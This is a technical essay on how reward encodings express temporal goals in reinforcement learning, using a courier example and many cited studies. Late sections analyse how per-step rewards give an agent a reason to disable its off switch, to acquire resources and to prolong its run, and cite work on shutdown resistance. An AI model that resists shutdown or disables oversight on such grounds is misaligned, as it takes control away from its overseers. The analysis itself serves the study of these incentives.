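A finite penalty D for dead ends can also rank a state below a dead end even though the agent could still reach the goal from it. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and reaches the goal with probability 0.01, otherwise leading to a dead end. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the dead end's 100. The paper fixes this by letting the agent give up and take the penalty whenever continuing would cost at least as much.

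*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies the same priorities for robots near steep slopes and staircases, where the probability of reaching the goal matters most and travel time comes second. A compromise called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) prioritizes runs that reach the goal but still lets a policy trade some probability of success for lower cost. According to *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, the best policies under GUBS can depend on more than the current state, which makes them harder to compute and use.

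### When time is what the designer wants

Designers often care about time, and then a reward of −1 per step may be the right objective. Planning researchers call the problem of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost a stochastic shortest path problem. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should generally start from real costs, such as time, energy and money, and stop counting them at the goal. It calls this "truecost" and contrasts it with rewards that designers adjust until the agent behaves as intended. If each step of the courier's journey uses battery power and the courier can always get through, a step penalty measures a real cost. But this is a different objective from F door, which only requires the courier to reach the door eventually.

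A commuting example from Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, shows how much the choice of question matters. A commuter can drive, cycle or take the train:

- Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which has a probability of 0.1.
- The train gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes with probability 0.99, but in the worst case it could be delayed indefinitely.
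- Cycling always takes 45 minutes.

The car, the train and the bicycle all reach work with probability 1, so the goal "eventually at work" doesn't distinguish between them. The car is best under a penalty for each minute of travel, and the train is best under a bonus for arriving within 40 minutes. A commuter who must be certain of arriving within an hour can cycle, but the average trip is shorter if they try the train first and go home for the bicycle after three delays in a row. That plan takes at most 58 minutes and averages about 37.

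### Deadlines

If the designer mainly wants the parcel to arrive on time, the goal "door within k steps" expresses that directly. The courier gets a one-off bonus of 1 if T ≤ k and nothing otherwise. The expected return is the probability of meeting the deadline, so this reward passes all three checks for the deadline goal. Of the courier's two routes, the fast one has the higher expected return for k from 10 to 39, and the slow one does from 40 on. The deadline goal is also finitary, so the limit on learning F g does not apply to it.

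A deadline requires a clock in the state. Randour and colleagues pair each state with the time elapsed, up to the deadline, plus one extra value for "too late". Meeting the deadline then becomes a problem of reaching certain joint states, which a one-off bonus can encode. With 50 squares and a deadline of 100 steps, the courier has at most 50 × 102 = 5,100 joint states. Minimising expected time is easier because a policy needs only the current square, whereas the best action under a deadline can also depend on the time left. A courier with 15 steps left should take the fast route, since the slow one can no longer succeed.

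With a deadline, a parcel that arrives one step late is worth as little as one that never arrives, so a courier that has missed the deadline has no reason to finish the job. A tight deadline can also encourage risk-taking. Suppose the deadline is 30 steps, one route always takes 35, and another takes 20 or 60 with equal probability. The second route is slower on average, but only it can meet the deadline. *Approximation Algorithms for Route Planning with Nonlinear Objectives* (2015) studies cases like this, where every path has an average travel time longer than the deadline.

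### How the encodings affect learning

Designers also choose step penalties because they can help an agent find the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that penalising every action makes certain exploration problems tractable. Suppose a learner keeps a table of estimated values that all start at 0. With only a bonus at the goal, every estimate stays at 0 until the first success, so the learner wanders at random. With a penalty, the estimate for each action the learner tries falls below the estimates for untried actions, which pushes the learner towards new parts of the environment.

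Koenig and Simmons show that changing the initial value estimates can also make the problems tractable. A designer can therefore start with high estimates and leave the one-off bonus, and the goal it expresses, unchanged.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compared three rewards on a chain of 60 states: 1 at the goal, a penalty of 1 per step, and both together. The agent started at one end and had to reach the other, using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. It learned the correct actions faster with the two rewards that included a penalty. The calculated gap in value between the best and second-best actions was about 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the penalty and 0.0509 for both. Without discounting, the gap for the goal reward would be 0, because a step in the wrong direction only delays arrival.

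The advantage seems to depend on how hard the goal is to find. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained neural networks on Mountain-Car with either +1 at the goal or −1 per step, and sent the car back to the start at random times during training. They did 2,048 training runs for each reset rate. In a version with a deeper valley, moderate resetting sped up learning with the goal reward because the car found the goal more often. With the step penalty, moderate resetting made little difference, and very frequent resets did slight harm. In the standard valley, the car found the goal reliably without resets, and resetting helped with neither reward. These results suggest that finding the goal was the main obstacle only for the one-off reward in the deeper valley.

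However, step penalties don't always solve the problem. *NFQ2.0* (2025) reports five training runs on swinging up and balancing a pole, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step outside the goal area. One run never found the goal area in 300 episodes and so learned nothing useful. In the other runs, performance improved quickly after the first success, and a single demonstration was enough to guide learning towards the goal.

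Making the penalty depend on distance can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns. *Numeric Reward Machines*, by Levina, Pappas and colleagues, compares a machine that gives a reward of 1 at the end of a task with one that gives a penalty at every step equal to the distance to the next target. On a 41 × 41 grid, agents with the distance penalty learned faster, even though the other machine had extra rewards to guide the agent. Agents with the distance penalty found the shortest path to a single target, but when they had to visit two or three targets in order, they settled on worse behaviour until the researchers raised the final reward to 10,000 or 100,000. A likely reason is that reaching one target replaces a small penalty with a large one for the distance to the next, so an agent that discounts future rewards may prefer to stay near the first target.

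*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a step penalty with a recurring bonus on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. One version gave +1 for every step on the target, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Another added a penalty for distance from the target. The third gave −1 per step until the arm reached the target and was almost still, which ended the episode. Each version had 30 training runs with the same learning algorithm and settings.

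Policies trained with the step penalty learned most slowly and least steadily, but were the best by the end of training. They reached the target about three times faster on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed on the target longer, although they had received no reward for doing so. Their faster arrival is surprising, because a recurring bonus and a step penalty favour the same behaviour for an arm that stays on the target after arriving. The difference must therefore come from the learning process or from the other changes to the task. Only the step-penalty version required the arm to arrive almost at rest, which may explain why it stayed there.

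Vasan and colleagues also use time limits without capping the total penalty. When an arm runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position, but the target stays the same and the penalties continue. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 per reset, an arm that fails three times and then succeeds after 25 steps receives −385, which includes the full penalty for each failed attempt.

The same approach worked on four real robots, which learned from camera images with about 1 to 4.5 hours of experience per training run. The researchers first chose time limits, aiming for an untrained robot to reach the target by chance about 10 times in 20,000 steps.

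## Rewards and penalties for staying safe always

The goal G s, which requires s to hold at every step, can only be settled as false. No step marks its success, so a designer has to penalize failure or reward the steps before it. The usual encodings are a single penalty at the first violation, a penalty at every unsafe step, and a bonus at every safe step until the first violation. Returns below are undiscounted sums unless stated otherwise.

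Suppose the courier has to stay dry through a shift of 100 steps and can choose between two routes. The first cuts a corner of the wet area, so the courier always gets wet at step 50 and is dry again at step 51. The second runs along a ledge, where the courier stays dry with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips off at step 51 and spends the last 50 steps in the water. The corner route never satisfies G not-wet, and the ledge route satisfies it with probability 0.9.

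In the table, N is the step of the first violation and V is the number of unsafe steps in the run.

| Encoding | Return after a violation | Return without one | Corner route | Ledge route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off penalty of 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Penalty of 1 per unsafe step | −V | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Bonus of 1 per safe step until the first violation | N − 1 | 100 | 49 | 95 |

The one-off penalty passes all three checks. Its expected return is the satisfaction probability minus 1, so the two rank policies the same way. It needs a little memory, because the reward depends on whether the courier has been wet before. A reward machine can supply that memory, giving a reward of −1 on the move into the "failed" sink and 0 on the sink's loop.

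The standard translation of G not-wet produces the safe-step bonus. This bonus ranks the two routes correctly here only because of when the courier gets wet. If the corner came at step 98, the corner route would earn 97, more than the ledge route's 95, even though the courier would still get wet every time.

### Counting violations

The per-step penalty ranks the routes in the wrong order. The ledge route has an average penalty of 5, which is the 0.1 probability of getting wet multiplied by the 50 wet steps that follow. Under G not-wet, only the probability of getting wet matters, because the first wet step makes the formula false and later ones don't change that.

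Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as two separate safety requirements. One limits the expected number of unsafe steps, and the other limits the probability that any step is unsafe. An inequality links them:

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V]

The probability of a violation is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, because every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step. Keeping the expected count below 0.05 therefore also keeps the probability below 0.05. Some researchers limit the count instead of the probability because a sum is much easier to optimise. But a limit on the count can be far too strict. A limit of 0.1 on the expected count would rule out the ledge route, even though its probability of a violation is exactly 0.1.

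The difference matters less when perfect safety is possible. If some policy always keeps the agent dry, its expected count is 0, and any policy with a chance of letting the agent get wet has a higher count. The per-step penalty then selects exactly the policies that satisfy G not-wet with probability 1. It can select the wrong policy only when every policy carries some risk.

An infinite penalty has a similar limitation. In *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan describe a reward machine for the earlier coffee task, with mail added. It gives 1 for completing the task, −∞ for stepping on a decoration, and 0 otherwise. If the robot can be certain of completing the task safely, the best policy will do so. But if every policy has some chance of hitting a decoration, they all tie at −∞, as they did under the step penalty for F door.

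### Acting after the goal is lost

When the courier slips off the ledge, its goal is settled as false. The per-step penalty still subtracts 1 from its return for each further step in the water, so the courier has a reason to climb out. The third check fails because the courier's actions after settlement change its return.

Designers often want the courier to have a reason to leave the water, since staying there may ruin its motors and its parcel. A one-off penalty gives it no such reason. A bonus for deliveries can make this worse, because once the courier has been penalized, it can take the shortest route to every door for the rest of the shift, even straight through the water. A designer who objects to that wants more than G not-wet, which only requires that the courier never get wet.

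The per-step penalty expresses the goal "spend as few steps in the water as possible", which is a quantity to minimise rather than a condition that is either met or not. It suits harms that build up with exposure, such as radiation, but fits a lift shaft poorly because the first step in does all the damage.

A designer can also write recovery as a temporal goal, such as "whenever wet, dry again within 5 steps". The corner route always meets this goal, and the ledge route meets it with probability 0.9. Alternatively, the designer can rank policies by their probability of never getting wet and use the expected number of wet steps only to break ties. This ranks the ledge route first and still gives a courier that falls in a reason to climb out.

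### Survival time and the chance of never failing

In an endless run, the safe-step bonus adds up without limit, so it fails the second check. It also fails the first, because any chance of staying dry forever makes the expected return infinite, just as any chance of reaching the door did with the recurring bonus for F door.

Now suppose each step carries a risk p of getting wet, however carefully the courier moves. The chance of staying dry for n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. The expected number of safe steps before the first violation is (1 − p)/p, or roughly 1/p.

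| Risk per step | Chance of never failing | Expected safe steps | Chance of a safe shift of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | about 100 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0 | about 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | about 10,000 | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | about 100,000 | 0.99 |

With the bonus, cutting the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 is worth about 900 rewards, and the next tenfold cut is worth about 9,000. If better sensors or spare parts cost the courier something, the bonus justifies paying ten times as much for each further tenfold cut, however small the risk already is.

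There is a good case for calling this a fault. G s gives a run a value of at most 1, while the bonus gives an agent a reason to keep acquiring resources to protect itself, and to prolong the run if it can. The bonus can also favour gambles. A policy that fails immediately with probability 0.9, and otherwise runs at a risk of 0.00001 per step, averages about 10,000 safe steps, ten times as many as a policy with a steady risk of 0.001 per step.

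On the other hand, every real machine fails eventually, so G s is 0 for all of them and gives no reason to prefer a careful courier to a reckless one. Engineers often want a long average time between failures, and the bonus measures something very close to that. On this view, the problem is the formula, because it leaves out a difference that matters to its designer.

Using a fixed period avoids most of this dispute. "Dry for the whole 1,000-step shift" is a finitary goal, and a one-off penalty encodes it exactly. The last column of the table shows that this goal separates the careful courier from the reckless one. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and once the risk is down to 0.00001 per step, further improvement can add at most 0.01. However, the designer has to choose the period, and the goal gives the courier no reason to stay dry after step 1,000.

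Averaging the rewards also restores a limit. Alur and colleagues prove that a reward of 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards preserves optimality under the long-run average, whereas no discounted reward does so in every environment. A run averages 1 if it never fails and 0 if it fails at any point. The expected average therefore equals the satisfaction probability, so every courier in the table also scores 0 on this measure.

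### The price of a violation

So far the courier has had nothing to do except stay dry. Suppose it also earns a bonus B for a delivery and pays a one-off penalty C if it gets wet. A riskier route raises the expected bonus by some amount, the gain, and raises the probability of getting wet by q. The courier prefers the riskier route whenever

gain > qC.

If B is 10, the dry route delivers 90 per cent of parcels, and the riskier route delivers all of them, the gain from the riskier route is 1. When q is 0.02, the courier takes the riskier route unless C is above 50. When q is 0.0001, C has to be above 10,000 to prevent this. As with the penalty for dead ends, no single C is high enough for every building. Doubling the bonus has the same effect on the choice as halving the penalty.

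A designer willing to trade some safety for deliveries should at least know the rate. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose checking it by finding the indifference point, the level of risk at which a gamble and its safe alternative score equally under the reward. For the courier, that level is the gain divided by C. When they checked published rewards for self-driving cars, they found that an agent maximizing even the most risk-averse one would accept a crash rate 2,000 times their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

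If safety has to come first, the question is how large C must be. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, answer it for tasks where entering an unsafe state ends the run. Their bound on the penalty is

(R_max − R_min) × D / K.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to end the run. K is the smallest difference that a choice between two policies makes to the probability of ending safely, which measures how much control the agent has. With a penalty above this bound, every optimal policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 1, D is 20 and K is 0.05, the bound is 440. If K is 0.005, it is 4,400.

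Computing D and K requires knowledge of every policy, which a learning agent doesn't have. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead let the agent estimate the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has encountered, and raise it as that gap grows. A larger penalty can slow learning, so they don't simply recommend an enormous one. They saw this slowdown in a small grid world with a lava square, where they compared penalties between 0 and 5.

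A delay before failure can also make the required penalty larger. A courier rolling too fast towards the water may lose its last chance to stop many steps before it falls in, and discounting shrinks the penalty over those steps. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments where the agent starts from a state in which it can avoid failure for certain. If the time from the point of no return to failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty is enough, and any larger one leaves the best policies unchanged. But the required penalty grows exponentially with that delay.

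*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a related setup, in which the agent can never leave an unsafe state and pays C at every step there:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

r_max and r_min are again the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and H is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of 50 steps, C must be above about 193 when γ is 0.9, but only above about 0.65 when γ is 0.99. These penalties continue after the goal is lost, but they pass the third check because the agent can't change them.

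A designer can also put a large weight on satisfying the formula instead of penalizing violations. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) add the task reward to λ times a proxy reward for satisfying the formula. They prove that the formula takes priority if λ is above (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)), where ε is a gap in formula reward between the best policies and all the others. With task rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, this threshold is 10,000. Designers rarely know ε, or even whether such a gap exists, so Shah and colleagues adjust λ by experiment.

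### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained optimisation keeps safety out of the reward. The agent maximises its task reward, but only among policies whose probability of a violation is at most some limit δ. If δ is 0.05, the agent can't take a route with a 0.1 risk of violation on every trip, however large the delivery bonus.

The agent can still take as much risk as the limit allows. Suppose the courier has a dry route and a faster one with a risk of 0.1. The best policy under a limit of 0.05 takes the faster route half the time, at random. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that a penalty can't express such a limit. In their example, the agent may take a risky action with probability up to 0.1. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the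 same return, including those that break the limit.

Many methods limit an expected total cost instead of a probability, which brings back the counting problem. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that a policy can meet such a limit on average while individual runs violate the safety condition. For example, the ledge route meets a limit of 5 expected wet steps even though one run in ten spends half its length in the water.

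In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) directly constrain the probability that the agent stays in a safe set for the whole run, requiring it to be at least 1 − δ. A training run counts as unsafe whether it has one unsafe step or fifty. At each update, the method takes the policy change that would improve the task reward fastest and looks for the closest change that satisfies a condition designed to preserve safety. If the initial policy is safe, any violation of the limit stays, with high probability, within a margin that shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update. Bias in the estimates limits how small that margin can get.

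The method was used to train one policy for whole-body movements on a humanoid robot and another to fly a small drone between waypoints without collisions. Both policies worked on the real machines without further training, although some assumptions behind the guarantee didn't hold in these experiments.

With a limit on the probability of failure, as with the one-off penalty, further violations don't count once a run has failed, so the agent can then pursue its task without regard to safety. If every route has a risk above the limit δ, no policy qualifies, and the designer has to specify separately what the agent should do.

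### Scoring a run by its worst step

Another approach replaces the sum with a minimum. Give each state a safety margin h, such as the courier's distance from the wet area, with negative numbers inside it. A run's score is its lowest margin. Compare two runs:

- Margins of 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 add up to 11, and the lowest is 1.
- Margins of 5, 5, 5, −1, 5 add up to 19, and the lowest is −1.

The sum is higher for the second run, which gets wet, while the minimum is higher for the first. The sign of the minimum shows whether the run satisfied G not-wet. Under the minimum, a run can't raise its score just by lasting longer, so the score has an upper limit whenever the margin does.

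The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay safe. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the standard equation for the best achievable score from a state s, where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a:

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes a state's value by adding the current reward to the value of the next state. Here the value is the lower of the current margin and the best score the agent can achieve from the next state. Standard algorithms assume a sum, so they need a different update rule. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives one for a closely related problem.

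Only the sign of the score corresponds to G not-wet. An agent that maximises the score will keep as far from the water as possible, even when one dry square would be enough. Now suppose the environment is random, and one policy always has a lowest margin of 1, while another has a lowest margin of 10 or −1 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected score, 4.5, but gets wet half the time. The expected worst-step score therefore fails the first check in a random environment.

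Li and colleagues, who assume deterministic movement, use the sign to choose the agent's objective. In states where it can still stay safe, the agent maximises its task reward using only actions that preserve this possibility. In all other states, it tries to minimise the worst future violation. This prevents the agent from accepting violations in exchange for task reward, and gives it an objective when it can no longer stay safe. In practice, the agent has to learn where the boundary between these states lies and can misjudge it. On simulated drones and aircraft, the method achieved the best or nearly the best task performance and rarely mistook unsafe states for safe ones.

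The worst-step score limits damage differently from the per-step penalty. Suppose a courier can't avoid the water and has to choose between fifty steps in a shallow puddle and one step in a deep one. The per-step penalty favours the deep puddle, while the worst-step score favours the shallow one.

### Language models with maintenance goals

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model read the history and replied with an amount to consume. Consumption raised the quantity, which also drifted at random. Each unit consumed earned a reward of 1. When the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, the model also received a penalty of 10 times the distance. The reward combines a per-step penalty with a small recurring bonus, but it doesn't reward excess, since even a step just outside the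 permitted range brings a penalty of more than 100.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested, mostly succeeded with a single quantity. With two independent quantities, both models repeatedly drove one quantity far above its target, often after many steps of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini gradually raised its consumption to 325 units per step and finished 10,978 above a target of 100. By then the penalty was about 110,000 per step.

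The rewards don't explain this behaviour, because consuming less would have earned more. The models were given these rewards only as text and were not trained on them, so the experiment doesn't show how different encodings would affect a trained agent. The experiment is also small, with 10 runs per model on each task, and it reports no overall success rates. Both models date from 2024.

In one run, GPT-4o mini began to limit the damage and then stopped. At step 62, one of its quantities was 48 above its target. The model consumed almost nothing for several steps, and the excess fell to 31. It then went back to consuming about 5 units at almost every step, and the quantity finished 131 above the target.

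## How ending the run changes what the reward asks for

The recurring bonus for F g and the safe-step bonus for G s did badly in the examples so far, which mostly added up rewards without discounting. On endless runs with a discount factor γ, though, each ranks policies exactly as its one-off counterpart does. Repeating the reward matters when the length of the run can vary, especially when the agent can change it.

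### Why the encodings agree on endless runs

Let T again be the step at which g first holds, and suppose the automaton then enters a sink that pays 1 at step T and at every later step, whatever the agent does. The discounted return is

γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + … = γᵀ/(1 − γ).

A one-off bonus returns γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, every run that reaches g therefore earns ten times as much under the recurring bonus, and a run that never reaches g earns 0 under both. Multiplying all returns by ten doesn't change which policy has the highest average return.

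For G s, let N be the step of the first violation, counting from 0. A one-off penalty returns −γᴺ. The safe-step bonus pays at steps 0 to N − 1, so it returns

1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) + (−γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

This is the one-off penalty's return multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), plus a constant that is the same for every run, so the ranking doesn't change.

The constant arises because adding c to every reward of an endless run adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to its return, however the run goes. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the recurring bonus for F g gives −1 at each step until g holds and 0 afterwards, which is the step penalty. All three usual encodings of F g therefore rank policies the same way here, by the average of γᵀ rather than by the satisfaction probability, so a fast, risky route can still score higher than a slower, safer one under all three.

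### What an ending takes away

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual convention, in which a run that ends enters a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever. Ending a run therefore replaces all its later rewards with zeros. The agent loses if those rewards would have been positive and gains if they would have been negative.

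When ending the run makes its length vary, adding a constant c to every reward can change which policy is best. Over a run of L steps, the constant adds c(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, so a positive c favours long runs and a negative c favours short ones.

Suppose the courier has delivered its parcel, the sink gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. Counted from the next reward, the total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If there is a 5 per cent chance after each reward that someone switches the courier off for good, each reward counts for 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the one before, and the expected total falls to 1/(1 − 0.855), or about 6.9. The courier would therefore give up as much as 3.1 in reward to disable the switch. With γ at 0.99, the two totals are 100 and about 16.8, so it would give up as much as 83. Under the one-off bonus, it would give up nothing to disable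 the switch, because it has no more reward to collect.

The one-off bonus has this advantage only after the delivery. A courier that is ten steps from the door and certain to arrive if nobody interferes has an expected return of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The 5 per cent risk per step cuts this to about 0.21, so the courier would give up as much as 0.14 of return to disable the switch. Here its reason for doing so comes from the goal itself, because the risk lowers the probability of ever delivering from 1 to about 0.6.

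For G not-wet, whether it is better to continue the run or end it can depend on the encoding. Suppose the courier has a 0.01 risk of getting wet at each step, γ is 0.99, and the courier can end its run at any time, after which it receives 0 reward.

- Under the one-off penalty, continuing is worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about −0.5, so the courier ends the run.
- Under the safe-step bonus, continuing is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about +50, so the courier prolongs it.

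On endless runs these two rewards rank policies the same way, because they differ by the same constant on every run: 100 × (−0.5) + 100 = 50. A courier that stops early forfeits the added 100. Which behaviour is right depends on whether the designer wants the courier to keep working, which the formula leaves out.

The undiscounted step penalty can even make failure earn more reward than success. Suppose the door is 20 steps away, and a pit 3 steps away ends the run. The courier's total is −3 if it falls into the pit and −20 if it reaches the door, so it heads for the pit unless the door gives a bonus of more than 17. If the run instead continued in the pit at −1 per step, the pit's total would fall without limit, and the door would have the higher total. Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.9, the door returns about −8.8, and the pit returns about −2.7 if it ends the run but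 −10 if it doesn't.

| Encoding | Effect of an ending while the goal is open | Effect once g has held or s has failed |
|---|---|---|
| One-off bonus for F g | loses the chance of the bonus | none |
| Recurring bonus for F g | loses the chance of any payment | loses the remaining payments |
| Step penalty for F g | avoids further penalties | none |
| One-off penalty for G s | avoids the risk of the penalty | none |
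| Safe-step bonus for G s | loses further bonuses | none |

### Terminal states and time limits

What counts as an ending is often determined by the training code rather than the reward. The original reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues have no terminal states. Their learning algorithm ends an episode when the environment reaches a dead end, and its final update counts only the immediate reward, as if all later rewards were zero.

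*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) uses a definition of a reward machine that includes terminal states. Only the other states have reward functions, so the machine gives no further reward after it reaches a terminal state. This removes the repeated reward for F door, but a terminal state is only appropriate where the goal is settled. If the designer made "delivered" terminal for the courier's full goal, the goal would change from "F door and G not-wet" to "dry until door".

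Brindise and colleagues also label each part of a formula as true, false or open during the run, which could help determine when to end the run in training. But a formula can still be labeled open after it is settled, because the algorithm judges it by its parts, which don't always show that the whole is settled.

Many training runs end only because time runs out. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the task itself lasts for a fixed time, the limit is part of the environment, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit exists only so that training can restart from varied situations, the learner should treat the run as if it had continued.

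Many algorithms estimate a state's value by bootstrapping, which means adding the reward r for the next move to γv(s′), where v(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. At a true ending, the target for the estimate is just r. Everywhere else, including at a time limit used only for training, it should be r + γv(s′). For a courier in the sink that gives reward at every step, with γ = 0.9, treating the limit as a true ending sets the value of the future to 0 when it should be 10. If the learner bootstraps at the limit, it again estimates the returns of an endless run, and the encodings agree on those returns.

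Several of their experiments show what a real or apparent ending does to behaviour:

- An agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump pays 1, and each later step in the trap costs 1. An agent that knows the time should wait until the last step and then jump, because the run ends before the trap costs anything.
- A simulated one-legged robot that knew its remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. Another, which didn't know the time and used no discounting, learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.
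- A car is nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5 per step. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 risk of a collision that ends the run. The only reward is 1 at the exit. Without a time limit, staying in the queue is certain to get there. With one, the trained agent chose between the two according to its position and the time left.

In the last example, the reward is a one-time bonus that matches the goal, and the time limit alone changes that goal from "eventually reach the exit" to "reach the exit before the deadline". When Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at time limits instead of treating them as the end of the task, a hopping robot trained on 200-step runs learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

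Later researchers adopted this treatment. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that it significantly improves results on simulated walking tasks, especially those where runs often reach the limit, and says that papers often leave the choice undocumented. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

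That paper also uses endings to discourage safety violations. A violation multiplies the discount factor by exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how strongly it counts. The simulator keeps running, but the future counts for less, as if the run had partly ended. With λc = 1, a future worth 10 counts for about 3.7. This deters an agent whose future rewards are positive, but an agent facing only penalties would gain from a violation because those penalties would shrink too, unless something else in the objective corrected for it.

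### When the sign of the reward does the work

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the reward after a run ends is 0 by default.

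The positive formula therefore acts as a survival bonus whether or not the agent imitates the expert well. In one example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30, the move from 2 to the goal earns about 0.48, and the move back earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's run is worth about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the agent earns more by looping than by copying the expert.

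The negative formula gives the agent a reason to finish early. Kostrikov and colleagues also examine a formula that allows both positive and negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. If a designer chooses the reward's sign to suit the task, the agent may perform well without having learned much from the demonstrations.

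Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the run ends, as for any other state. If that reward is r_end, the ending has a value of γr_end/(1 − γ) instead of 0. They found that learning this value step by step was more stable in practice than computing it from the formula.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out a weakness of this remedy. Some tasks can end in several ways, not all of them successful. If most of the reward comes from ending the run, the agent may not learn to tell these endings apart. If a courier's run can end either at the door or in the stairwell, the two endings need different values.

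### Stopping the run at success

Abate and colleagues train one policy on many temporal formulas, giving a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. For guarantee formulas, which require something good to happen eventually, they end the training episode at the first accepting state, because the run has then satisfied the formula. The agent therefore receives the reward only once, with a discounted value of γᵀ if it reaches that state at step T. Unlike the stop action described earlier, this method doesn't require an extra action from the agent.

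Other formulas in the same training mix can still give returns above 1, because their episodes continue after an accepting visit. Abate and colleagues normalise the rewards so that these differences in scale don't destabilise the training of one network on all the formulas. Rescaling by a positive factor doesn't change which policies are best for a given formula, so an agent that can collect more accepting visits by acting longer is still rewarded for doing so.

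They also give −1 for reaching a sink from which the formula can no longer be satisfied, so that the agent learns from failed episodes too. This penalty changes the objective. Suppose there is no discounting and the courier can either stand still or attempt a delivery that succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends in such a sink. The attempt earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average and standing still earns 0, so the courier stands still, although only the attempt could meet the goal.

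Ending the run at success also means that the agent gets no practice at what to do after a delivery. When it is deployed, its behaviour after a delivery depends on what it happens to carry over from other situations. The reward gives it no incentive to prolong the run, but doesn't train it to avoid causing problems afterwards.

### Reward over time and resistance to shutdown

Researchers who worry that AI systems might resist being turned off have studied more general forms of the switch-off calculation. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) compare a shutdown state, whose reward counts once, with recurrent states, which an agent can keep revisiting. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of 5, another state gives 0.1 on each visit, the agent can return to that state every ten steps, and γ is 0.99. The visits are worth about 1 in total,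 so shutting down is better. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.1 and the visits are worth about 52, so continuing is better.

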